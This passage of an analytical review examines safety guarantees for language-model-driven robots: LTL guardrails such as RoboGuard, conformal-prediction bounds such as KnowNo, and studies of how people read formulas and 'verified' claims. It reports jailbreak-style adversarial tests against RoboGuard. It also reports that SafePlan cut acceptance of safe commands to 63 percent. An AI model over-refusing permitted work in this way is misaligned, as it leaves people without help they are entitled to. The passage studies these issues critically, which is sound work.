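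Ninety-eight percent of the first drafts failed the check. None of the final outputs did, because the system only outputs formulas that pass. It returned a formula for 36 of the 50 inputs. The other 14 don't count as violations, whether the checking software crashed, the attempts ran out or no compliant formula existed. Li and colleagues also tested two reduced versions, each without one of the helper models. These returned a formula for only about 5 percent of the inputs, yet their violation rate was also 0 percent. That rate is therefore not evidence that the system works well, and the number of inputs that got a formula is a more useful result.

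The check can also pass formulas that nobody would want. No sequence satisfies a formula that contradicts itself, and the empty set lies inside every other set, so an impossible instruction complies with every safety rule. The paper's worked example is a milder case, in which the directions begin with driving straight for 200 metres. After three rounds of correction, that part of the formula requires the car either to drive straight for 200 metres at some point or never to do so. Every possible journey satisfies this, so the formula no longer requires the first leg of the route. Li and colleagues report 88 percent overall agreement in meaning between directions and formulas.

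The rule in the tests concerns turns, distances and arrival. It has no proposition for a pedestrian, another vehicle or a traffic light.

### RoboGuard: one theorem, several failure rates

Safety Chip needs an expert to check the formulas. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a second language model writes the formulas. A designer gives RoboGuard three general rules: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The second model uses these rules and the robot's current map of places and objects to write LTL formulas for that particular place. It isn't given the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to make it drop a rule. A program then checks the planner's proposal against the formulas. If the proposal breaks one, the program falls back on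 the safety specification.

The first version of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* states in "Remark IV.2" that the checking module "will always provide a safe control plan, as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposes. The version for *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, which accepted the paper in February 2026, presents the same sentence as "Theorem III.2" and gives a short proof based on earlier work on conflicting specifications. Ravichandran and colleagues state the condition for this guarantee directly after the theorem: safety depends on how well the inferred specification matches the designer's understanding of safety.

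Their experiments measure how often that condition fails. They gave the system harmful instructions in randomised simulated surroundings, with 210 trials for each way of presenting them, and counted the share that got through. A harmful plan counts as a failure even if it satisfies the formula, so this test could reveal failures that Safety Chip's 100 percent could not. With the most effective instructions prepared in advance, the share fell from 92.3 percent without RoboGuard to 2.3 percent with it. When the adversary also had access to RoboGuard itself, the share was between 2.5 and 5.2 percent, depending on the degree of access. All ten harmless tasks still worked.

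The first version's abstract puts the share of unsafe plans at "below 2.5%", while the journal version of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026) and the project page put it below 3 percent. Both describe the same result, 2.3 percent. The journal version's conclusion adds that the rate stays under 3 percent "even in adversarial settings", which doesn't fit the 3.8 and 5.2 percent the paper reports for an adversary with more access. The rate without RoboGuard depends just as much on the test. When the researchers simply asked for the harmful behaviour, the unprotected planner complied in only 1.3 percent of trials.

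In the most revealing experiment, the researchers weakened the model that writes the specification. In the simulated office building, 4.3 percent of the harmful instructions got through the complete system. The rate rose to 12.8 percent when the model wrote formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7 percent when the researchers also made its output more random. The theorem held in all three cases because the checking module enforced whatever formulas it received. The first version of the paper attributes the higher rates to "degraded specifications". The same guarantee therefore covered systems whose rates differed sixfold, and a buyer could not tell from the theorem alone which of the three was on offer.

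Ravichandran and colleagues report that the missed rules tended to involve complicated timing or subtle meaning, for instance that a hammer is a tool but can also be a weapon. The formulas also depend on the map. In a run on a real robot, the map initially contained no people, so the specification had no rule about them. The system added one as soon as the robot found a person. Until then, no plan could violate a rule about people, so every plan was safe "as determined by the safety specifications" with regard to them.

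### The same guardrail in another group's test

In 2026, Obi and colleagues compared their own system, SafeGate, with RoboGuard and SELP, the voting system described above. SafeGate applies fixed rules to the hazards that a language model has identified, then authorises the command, rejects it or asks for more information. The researchers classed 100 of the benchmark's 230 commands as unsafe and 83 as safe. All three safety systems used GPT-4o as their language model.

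| System | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands authorised (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt only | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt only | 0 | 10 |

RoboGuard authorised the commands in 28 of a further 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator, and SafeGate authorised none. Many of these commands break no rule. For example, "Bring the bottle to the person" is harmless or dangerous depending on what is in the bottle and who the person is. A checker that looks for rule violations finds none in such a command, while SafeGate can stop and ask for clarification.

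A competing group ran this test on its own benchmark, and that group also wrote the first set of hazard descriptions that SafeGate uses. RoboGuard's designers concentrated on deliberate misuse, and SELP's assumed that the user's command was acceptable, so neither system was built for this task. The 2.3 and 39 percent figures could both be correct, because a failure rate depends on the test cases as much as on the system. Nobody has measured the rate on the cases that a care home's residents would produce.

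### Counting refusals

About a year before SafeGate, *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) reported a 90.5 percent reduction in the acceptance of harmful commands. SafePlan is a structured prompt that has a language model check whether a command conflicts with law and social norms, with the organisation's rules, or with the individual's needs. The researchers tested it with three models on 621 written commands, 494 of them unsafe.

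The 90.5 percent reduction combines the results for all three models. Without SafePlan, they accepted 1,094 of 1,482 unsafe commands, or 74 percent. With it, they accepted 104, or 7 percent. In the same tests, acceptance of safe commands fell from 100 percent to 63 percent. The reduction doesn't account for these refusals, so a robot that refused every command would achieve 100 percent. The combined figure also doesn't show a weakness on assistive tasks, such as bringing things to people, which matter most for a household robot. Gemini 1.5 Pro with SafePlan accepted 28.9 percent of the unsafe commands on these tasks, compared with 4.7 percent on tasks that involve handling objects.

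The baseline for a reported reduction in unsafe behavior depends heavily on the prompt and the test. GPT-4o accepted 74 percent of the unsafe commands in the *SafePlan* baseline and none in the SafeGate comparison, which used a different prompt and different commands. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of household agents in which monitoring during execution cut unsafe actions by 65.37 percent. *SafePlan* measures accepted commands rather than actions, so comparing its percentage reduction with that one doesn't show which robot is safer.

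*SafePlan* also includes 18 tasks in a household simulator, chosen because they were known to cause errors in earlier systems. Here the researchers define success as

success = executed × (1 − crash rate) + faults correctly caught

A "crash" means that the generated code crashed the simulator, not that a robot hit something. Blocking faulty code counts as a success, which is reasonable for a test of a filter but leads to odd results. For example, in the tasks that referred to objects missing from the room, Gemini 1.5 Pro with SafePlan executed nothing and scored 100 percent.

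### Counting contact with people

Counting collisions comes closer to measuring injury than counting broken rules or accepted commands. Nukapotula and colleagues, whose learned formula flagged about half of the contacts in recorded runs, also used it to correct two existing navigation programs, neither of them a language model, in a simulated building with moving people. Each program ran 1,839 episodes with the correction and the same number without it. With the correction, the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 38.1 to 18.5 percent for the first program and from 30.1 to 5.2 percent for the second. The robots reached their destinations about as often with the correction as without it.

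In their conclusion, the researchers report a cut of 82 to 93 percent in "avoidable contacts". They call a contact avoidable if the robot was moving forward and the person was in front of it, so that stopping would have prevented it. The number of episodes that ended in any collision fell by less, 51 and 83 percent. Both sets of figures are correct, but only the second includes people hit from the side. Even with the correction, nearly one in five of the first program's episodes ended with the robot hitting someone. These tests also count a brush against a sleeve the same as a blow to the knee, so they measure how often harm could occur but not how serious it would be.

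### What 35 runs without a failure support

RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful instructions in a test on a real wheeled robot. The design doesn't guarantee this result, so the test provides real evidence, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

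(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 35, this gives p = 0.082. A system that fails in 8 percent of cases would still have no failures in 35 runs about one time in twenty. If the real robot's true failure rate were 2.3 percent, as in the simulation, it would have no failures in 35 runs 44 percent of the time. Zero failures in 35 runs therefore don't show that the real robot does better than the simulated one. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder scenarios in the simulation.

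| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 (SafeGate, simulated scenarios) | 9.5% |
| 35 (RoboGuard, real robot) | 8.2% |
| 100 (SafeGate, unsafe commands) | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers of runs, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by n, the number of runs. The limits in the table are optimistic because they assume independent runs. RoboGuard's 35 instructions were five rewordings of each of seven harmful behaviours. If the system always treats rewordings of the same behaviour alike, there were only seven independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 35 percent. The limit also applies only to situations like the ones in the test. It is a rate per harmful instruction, and most people don't ask a household robot to hurt anyone.

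The calculation doesn't apply to AutoSafeLTL's 36 compliant formulas. The system had already discarded every formula that failed, so these are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### From runs to hours

IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour, and one per million hours is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that λ is below one in a million hours, this chance has to be at most 5 percent at λ = 10⁻⁶:

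T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours

One robot would have to run day and night for about 342 years without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working eight hours a day, would need just over a year. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

The published experiments are much smaller than this. If each of RoboGuard's 35 runs had lasted ten minutes, the robot would have operated for just under six hours. Even with no failures in that time, the true rate could still be about one failure every two hours, roughly 500,000 times the target. The fleet would also have to accumulate its hours in the homes or workplaces where the robots will be used, with people nearby and the same software throughout. A new language model could write different specifications from the same three rules, as the change from 4.3 to 25.7 percent shows,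 so the fleet would have to restart its count after every such update.

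## Statistical bounds: what a guaranteed success level covers

Before deploying a robot, researchers can also use test data to decide when it should act alone and when it should ask a person. The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to calculate how many candidate answers a system must keep for the right one to be among them at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to language-model planners in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In the abstract, they write that their system, KnowNo, provides "statistical guarantees on task completion". This is a coverage guarantee, so it allows a stated share of failures.

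### How KnowNo decides when to ask

In the paper's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. Two bowls stand on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and heating the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo handles the command in four steps:

1. A language model writes four candidate actions, A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
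2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as confidence scores.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a fixed threshold. These options form the prediction set.
4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or, if it isn't in the set, stops the robot.

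The threshold comes from a calibration set of 400 situations in which people have marked the right option. For each situation, the program subtracts the model's confidence in the right option from 1. A high result means that the model gave the right answer little credit. The program sorts the 400 results from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where N is the number of examples, ε is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For 400 examples and a 15 percent error rate, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the program takes the 341st result, q̂. The threshold is 1 − q̂.

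Suppose q̂ is 0.80, so the threshold is 0.20. If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal bowl, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the model assigns 0.85 to one bowl, the robot puts that bowl in the microwave without asking, even if it is the metal one.

The method works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to land at any of the 401 places in the sorted list. The chance that it lands no higher than the 341st is at least 341/401, or just over 85 percent, and in all those cases the right option passes the threshold. With y for the right option and C(x) for the prediction set in situation x, the guarantee is

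P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model only makes the robot ask for help more often. A coverage figure therefore means little without the help rate. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 percent, but the share of cases in which the robot needed help rose from 67 to 86 percent. In an extreme case reported in *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), the prediction sets of a small model not yet trained for the task contained all six possible actions at every step. Coverage was 100 percent, but a person had to make every decision. After training, coverage was 98.7 percent and the robot needed help at 9.7 percent of steps.

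### One calibration set or the average of many

The probability in the formula is an average over every calibration set the researchers might have drawn, but a robot in use has only one. At rank 341, nearly half of those sets would give coverage slightly below 85 percent in the long run, and about one in a hundred would give less than 81 percent.

Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter bound that holds for the set they actually have, with 99 percent confidence:

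coverage ≥ the δ-quantile of Beta(N + 1 − v, v), with v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

Here δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set, 0.01 in the paper, and ε̂ is the error rate used to set the threshold. The beta distribution describes how coverage varies from one calibration set to another. To get 85 percent coverage from 400 examples, v has to be 44, which makes ε̂ about 11 percent instead of 15 and sets the threshold from the 357th result instead of the 341st. The threshold drops, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

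Even the stricter bound applies to the average over a mix of situations, so it does not guarantee the same success level for a particular home, user or hazard. Suppose nine in ten situations come from tidy homes, where coverage is 92 percent, and the rest from cluttered homes, where it is 22 percent. Overall coverage is 85 percent, as guaranteed, although the right action is usually missing from the set in a cluttered home. Similarly, if one command in a hundred involves the microwave, the robot could get all of those commands wrong and use only one of the 15 percentage points of error that the guarantee allows.

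### Four assumptions, and a kitchen where one failed

Ren and colleagues state the four assumptions they need to get from "the right option is in the set" to "the robot completes the task".

- New situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the condition as exchangeability, meaning that old and new examples could trade places without changing the statistics. In the KnowNo experiments, the researchers generated both from the same mix. For real homes, they imagine the robot collecting examples with its user. Labelling 400 of them took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for longer plans.
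- People help correctly. If the robot asks in 67 percent of cases and people answer 5 percent of its questions wrongly, up to 3.4 percent more tasks fail, and the guaranteed 85 percent drops to 81.6.
- The text given to the model describes the objects fully. If the camera software reports two bowls without saying that one is metal, the model has no way to tell which is dangerous.
- The robot can carry out the chosen action.

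The last assumption failed in the kitchen experiment. A wheeled robot with an arm picked things up from an office counter and put them in a drawer or one of three waste bins. Some commands were only ambiguous, while others, like the one about the bowls, could lead to an unsafe action. In another experiment, a fixed arm sorted toy food over several steps.

| Experiment | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
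|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, robot never asks | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |

The bound on plans held in the kitchen, but the robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks, nine points below the target. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that a correct plan succeeds. But the abstract refers to "task completion", and the robot did not complete tasks at the promised rate. Ren and colleagues name the assumption that correct plans succeed, together with the one about objects, as their primary limitation. The model alone chose a correct plan in only 62 percent of trials (second row), so much of the result depends on the person.

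*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) expresses the chance of success as the probability that the plan fits the instruction multiplied by the probability that the robot can execute it. In the kitchen, the robot completed about 87 tasks for every 100 correct plans. If that ratio held elsewhere, a robot guaranteed to plan correctly 85 percent of the time would complete about 74 percent of its tasks.

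Execution is still a problem for newer robots. *ReSkill* (2026) reports 62 successes in 80 real trials of eight tasks (77.5 percent), 12.5 percentage points lower than in a simulation of the same scenes. The programs were fixed in advance and no large model ran during the trials, so the failures were not caused by a language model changing its plan halfway.

### From one decision to a whole mission

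A bound on single decisions weakens quickly over a long plan. If each of ten steps is right 85 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 20 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues solve this by calibrating on complete sequences. They score each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step, so confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 give a score of 0.4. If the lowest confidence passes the threshold, the others do too, so a single threshold covers the whole plan.

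*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to missions with rules about the order of subtasks. Its planner, HERACLEs, takes an LTL formula whose propositions are subtasks written in ordinary words, such as "deliver an apple to location E". A conventional planning program works out which subtask can come next. The language model then picks actions for that subtask one at a time, from a list of 17 in the main tests. If several actions pass the threshold, HERACLEs first checks for another subtask that would also advance the mission, and requests human help only if there is none.

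The theorem states that the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − α of its missions, where α is the permitted failure rate. It assumes that the robot's skills never fail, that users give correct help, and that new missions come from the same distribution as the calibration missions. It also assumes that every mission is feasible and that the robot knows what each object is and where it is.

The theorem is also limited to co-safe LTL, which lacks the "always" operator. In the opening coffee example, it would allow "not outside until the lid is on" and "eventually delivered", but not "never drive while someone is within half a metre". An engineer could use "until" to forbid driving that close during the delivery. But HERACLEs' propositions describe subtasks the robot accomplishes, and the objects in its model of the world don't move. The bound therefore covers finishing errands in the right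 order, and the formula can't express a permanent rule about people.

Wang and colleagues tested the planner on 111 missions with a target success rate of 90 percent. It produced the correct plan for 93.3 percent of missions with one of Meta's older Llama models and for 91 percent with another. It needed human help at rates of 9 and 20 percent, respectively, compared with 81 and 67 percent for KnowNo on the same missions. The success rates count correct plans because the researchers assumed perfect execution in this comparison.

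They also drew 20 new calibration sequences for each mission and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. This is a fair test of the averaged bound, but recalibrating a household robot before every errand would be impractical. A robot that reused one set of 20 sequences would have a much weaker assurance. With a 90 percent target, about 5 percent of such sets would give coverage below about 78 percent, and about 1 percent would give coverage below about 71 percent.

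### Bounds that include movement and perception

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. In its system, UPS, a learned controller proposes ten possible movements for a robot arm. A second learned model predicts each movement's outcome, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, for example "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". Another vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If only "none of the above" passes the threshold, the robot asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

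This changes what the guarantee counts as success. A justified request for help is now a correct outcome, even though the robot hasn't done the task. In one test on a real arm, the task was to put a cup into the bin for clean or for dirty items, and the target was 85 percent. The rates that Yuan and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of trials:

| Outcome in 40 trials | Before learning from corrections | After |
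|---|---|---|
| Task completed as intended | 30 | 34 |
| Justified request for help | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong or failed action | 3 | 6 |
| Unnecessary request for help | 1 | 0 |

Before the extra learning, the system chose correctly in 36 of 40 trials, or 90 percent, but completed only 75 percent of the tasks. Afterwards it completed 85 percent, but wrong or failed actions rose from three to six because the robot no longer asked for help in any trial. The numbers are small enough for this to be chance, and putting a cup in the wrong bin is harmless, but a robot's success rate can rise while it also makes more wrong movements.

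UPS replaces the assumption of perfect execution with the weaker assumption that the predicted outcomes are accurate and the descriptions are correct and complete. Coverage was slightly below the target in simulation and in a task that required fitting a block into a hole. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model identifies all the objects in an image correctly. It separately estimates the probability that the plan satisfies a set of temporal-logic rules. When the perception score is too low, the robot looks again before it acts. Separate bounds show where the risk comes from, and their error rates add up as those of a proof's assumptions do. Both calculations assume that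 new images resemble the calibration images.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers path planning for a robot that has to reach its destination while keeping a certain distance from each object, depending on the object's type. The bound covers the share of missions completed despite perception errors, and needs no model of the sensors' noise. Like the obstacle check by Hafez and colleagues, it concerns physical distance, but somebody still has to choose the right distances.

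### When the home differs from the calibration data

Few homes will match a calibration set exactly. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the resulting loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between the calibration situations and those in a new home is 0.1, an 85 percent guarantee falls to 75 percent. Estimating that distance requires data from the new home or assumptions about it. The paper also describes a running test that can signal when new data no longer resemble the calibration data.

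Researchers can also prepare for particular changes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a diffusion model, an image-generation technique, to produce synthetic examples of the changed surroundings, then calibrates the planner with a margin for the remaining difference. The results come from a simulator. The paper leaves for future work surroundings that change more than once and people who react to what the robot does, both of which are found in a household.

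*CoFineLLM* also tests its planner under conditions that its guarantee does not cover. Wang and colleagues calibrated the planner on a grid with keys, balls and boxes, then gave it 80 missions on a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Coverage was 98.1 percent with their training method and 95.1 percent with ordinary training, against a target of 95 percent. This is encouraging, but the new missions were of the same four types as the old ones, and the sample was small. About four failures in 80 missions are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11 percent.

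Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, so they have no list of candidate plans to calibrate. Researchers instead use conformal prediction to set the threshold for a failure alarm. *SAFECAST* (2026) finds that these alarms work better under changed conditions if the training and calibration data include deliberately altered scenes. Such an alarm can stop a movement that is going wrong, but only after the movement has begun.

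### A day with a 15 percent failure rate

Suppose a robot in a care home carries out 20 tasks a day and just meets an 85 percent guarantee. It fails at three tasks on an average day and at about 1,100 in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without any is

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039

or about one day in 26. On roughly one day in six, the robot fails at least five times. At the 76 percent completion rate from the kitchen experiment, it would fail nearly five times on an average day.

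The home's manager can't tell from this how many people get hurt, because failing at a task and causing harm are different events.

| | Nobody is hurt | Somebody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The right person gets a cup of tea | A child gets the coffee she was promised and scalds herself |
| Task failed | The robot brings the wrong cup, or stops and waits | The robot heats the metal bowl and starts a fire |

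KnowNo's bound limits the total of the bottom row but not the right-hand column, which contains all the injuries. If one failure in 10,000 hurts someone, the robot's failures cause about one injury every nine years. If one in 100 does, they cause 11 injuries a year. The robot meets the same 85 percent guarantee in both cases, and neither figure includes injuries from completed tasks.

KnowNo's failures also differ in how dangerous they are. When the set contains several options but not the right one, the person stops the robot and the task remains undone. When the only option in the set is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. Both failures count equally against the 15 percent. The kitchen results likewise combine commands about rotten fruit with commands about metal in the microwave.

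Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, try to keep dangerous options out of the set. Their system asks the language model whether each action is "possible and safe" in the given scene and multiplies the option's confidence score by the answer. In their illustration, this eliminates the metal bowl. However, the same model both proposes the actions and judges their safety. The paper also mainly measures success rates, help rates and prediction set sizes, which don't distinguish dangerous failures, such as a fire, from harmless ones, such as a wrong cup.

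Lowering the permitted error rate, ε, helps only up to a point. A useful threshold requires at least 1/ε − 1 calibration examples, so an error rate of one in 10,000 requires 9,999. Labelling them would take about 37 hours at the speed reported for KnowNo's single decisions. The threshold would then depend on the one example where the model had least confidence in the right answer, so the robot would probably ask about almost everything. The bound would still cover only wrong plans, not spills or harm from correctly following an instruction, such as delivering hot coffee to a small child. To bound harm, researchers would have to record for each calibration example whether anyone could have been hurt, including when the robot did exactly what it was told.

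## Studies of people: can readers tell what a formula or a guarantee says?

Some guarantees depend on a person reading and approving a formula, as experts do in SafePilot and Safety Chip. Several studies have tested how well people read such formulas and found that even trained people often get them wrong. Much less research covers what "verified" or "guaranteed" means to people who never see the formula.

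### Explaining a formula and writing one

A roboticist gave a talk with a mistake in its introduction to LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Two people who were there later studied the problem with others. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested 57 students taking a logic course, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants explained short formulas in English, turned English sentences into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula.

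When writing formulas, the students most often left out "always". In the coffee example, they would write ¬(driving ∧ close) instead of G ¬(driving ∧ close). Without the G, the rule applies only to the first state, when the robot is still in the kitchen, so a plan passes the check even if the robot later drives close to someone in the hallway. When explaining formulas, about half of the 57 students wrongly thought that "p until q" could be true even if q never happened.

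In a 2024 follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested new groups. Some of their questions covered a variant of LTL for sequences that end. The error rates aren't comparable between rows because the questions differed.

| Study | Participants | Wrong when explaining a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
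| 2022 | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 2022 | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 2022 | 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 2024 | 22 students on a course about autonomous agents | 16% | 21% |
| 2024 | 18 students on the same course a year later | 16% | 25% |
| 2024 | 24 researchers, most of them from a symposium on temporal logic | 20% | 34% |
| 2024 | 31 beginners, before their lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
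| 2024 | 24 beginners, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than explaining them. If checking a formula is also easier and more reliable than writing one, that would justify having an expert approve a language model's output, but neither study tested approval. An approver sees the English rule and a finished formula together and has to notice any difference between them. Someone who has just read the rule may see what they expect in the formula, whereas the participants who explained formulas had no such hint. The explaining and writing questions also used partly different formulas. Greenman and colleagues leave open whether going from logic to English is generally less error-prone than the reverse, and say that evidence on this would be very useful.

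The error rates may not apply to everyday rules. The researchers picked questions that had produced mistakes in a first round with 90 students, which probably raised the rates. But the formulas were short, and a robot's full specification is usually longer.

### Deciding whether a robot's rules are good enough

An expert who approves a specification may also have to validate it, which means judging whether its rules are adequate. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every route it allowed would win the game, whether no route could satisfy it, or whether it allowed routes that lose.

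On average, participants answered 45 percent of the questions correctly. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50 percent, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning route. In a safety review, wrongly accepting a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the accepted rules permit an accident.

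Presenting the specification as English text or a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and no less so when wrong, so an expert's confidence is little evidence that the approval is right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

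Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve accuracy by making people work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a simpler game in which the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid". Two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or one losing route that satisfied it before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

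| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes required, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. The overall 65 percent also isn't an improvement on the earlier 45 percent, because guessing between two answers already gives 50 percent. One participant's useful approach was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and then look for a way the rules would let it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding such loopholes, like lawyers and compliance officers.

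In both experiments, most participants were members of the public who had just learned the notation, and they were judging a game. An engineer reviewing rules for a familiar robot may do better. But rules for a home may be harder to judge than rules for these games, which had fixed opponents and a clear definition of winning, because a home has moving people and no complete list of what could go wrong.

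### Judging examples instead of formulas

People may do better if they never have to judge the formula. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe a tool called PICK. It starts with several candidate formulas for the same instruction and calculates examples that some candidates allow and others forbid. The user accepts or rejects each example, and the tool drops candidates that repeatedly conflict with the user's answers. For the coffee robot, a parent who knows no logic could reject an example in which it passes 30 centimetres from a child.

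Fifty online participants, who did not have to know LTL, used PICK for three tasks and ended up with the right formula 56 percent of the time. In the two studies by Greenman's group, trained people who wrote formulas for the same tasks succeeded 43 and 44 percent of the time. PICK's users did clearly better in only one of the three tasks. The comparison isn't randomised, and PICK's users had the advantage that the right formula was always among the candidates.

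Prasad and colleagues also ran controlled studies with two other notations, comparing participants who used PICK with participants who only read the candidates. One notation was regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. In one task, participants needed an expression for valid calendar dates, and all four candidates were wrong. Of 50 people who read the list without PICK, 32 chose a wrong expression and only 13 recognised that none was right. With PICK, 66 to 70 percent rejected all four. The 32 wrong choices are the closest these studies come to measuring how often people approve a faulty formula. PICK's result is harder to interpret because, in the tests with the other notation, its users were also more likely to reject every candidate when one was correct.

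Two other recent systems also spare users the notation. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that learns a formula from a person who labels sequences and answers questions in ordinary language. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system that translates each formula back into English for the user. With the four larger language models tested, people accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions. This shows that they were nearly always satisfied, but not that the formulas were right.

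### What people take "verified" to mean

Most people affected by a household robot will never see a formula, only a word such as "verified". No published experiment seems to have tested how lay readers, engineers or robot users understand such words when applied to a robot directed by a language model. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of trust between people and autonomous systems, listed how such assurances affect trust as an open question for experiments. For *VeriPlan* (2025), 12 people tried a language-model planner with a built-in verification program, but the study evaluated the tool and its features. The idea that people read "provably safe" as a promise that nobody will get hurt is therefore a plausible assumption.

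Experiments on two other products address a similar question. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group read about a human adviser. The other three read about a program, described with no quality claim, with a certificate from the inspection company TÜV, or with the statement that its correct functioning "has been formally proven".

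| Description of the program | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality claim | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

The three groups differed significantly only in how well they felt they understood the program, not in trust or in the amount they invested. People who read that the program was verified felt surer that they knew how it worked and where its limits lay, although the text explained very little about either. Tausch and colleagues didn't test whether these people actually understood it better. Learning whether the investment had made or lost money affected trust far more than any description of the program.

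Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, came closer to testing comprehension. In interviews, ten people used a password manager with a green icon next to the parts that could be formally verified. Six correctly named the verified parts, three thought the whole product was verified, and one didn't know. One of the three said this was because the icon appeared in several places. With ten people, the true share who make this mistake could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The researchers also worried that their own explanation had led people to confuse verification with security. From the interviews and a survey of 200 people, they conclude that formal verification makes people more willing to use a password manager.

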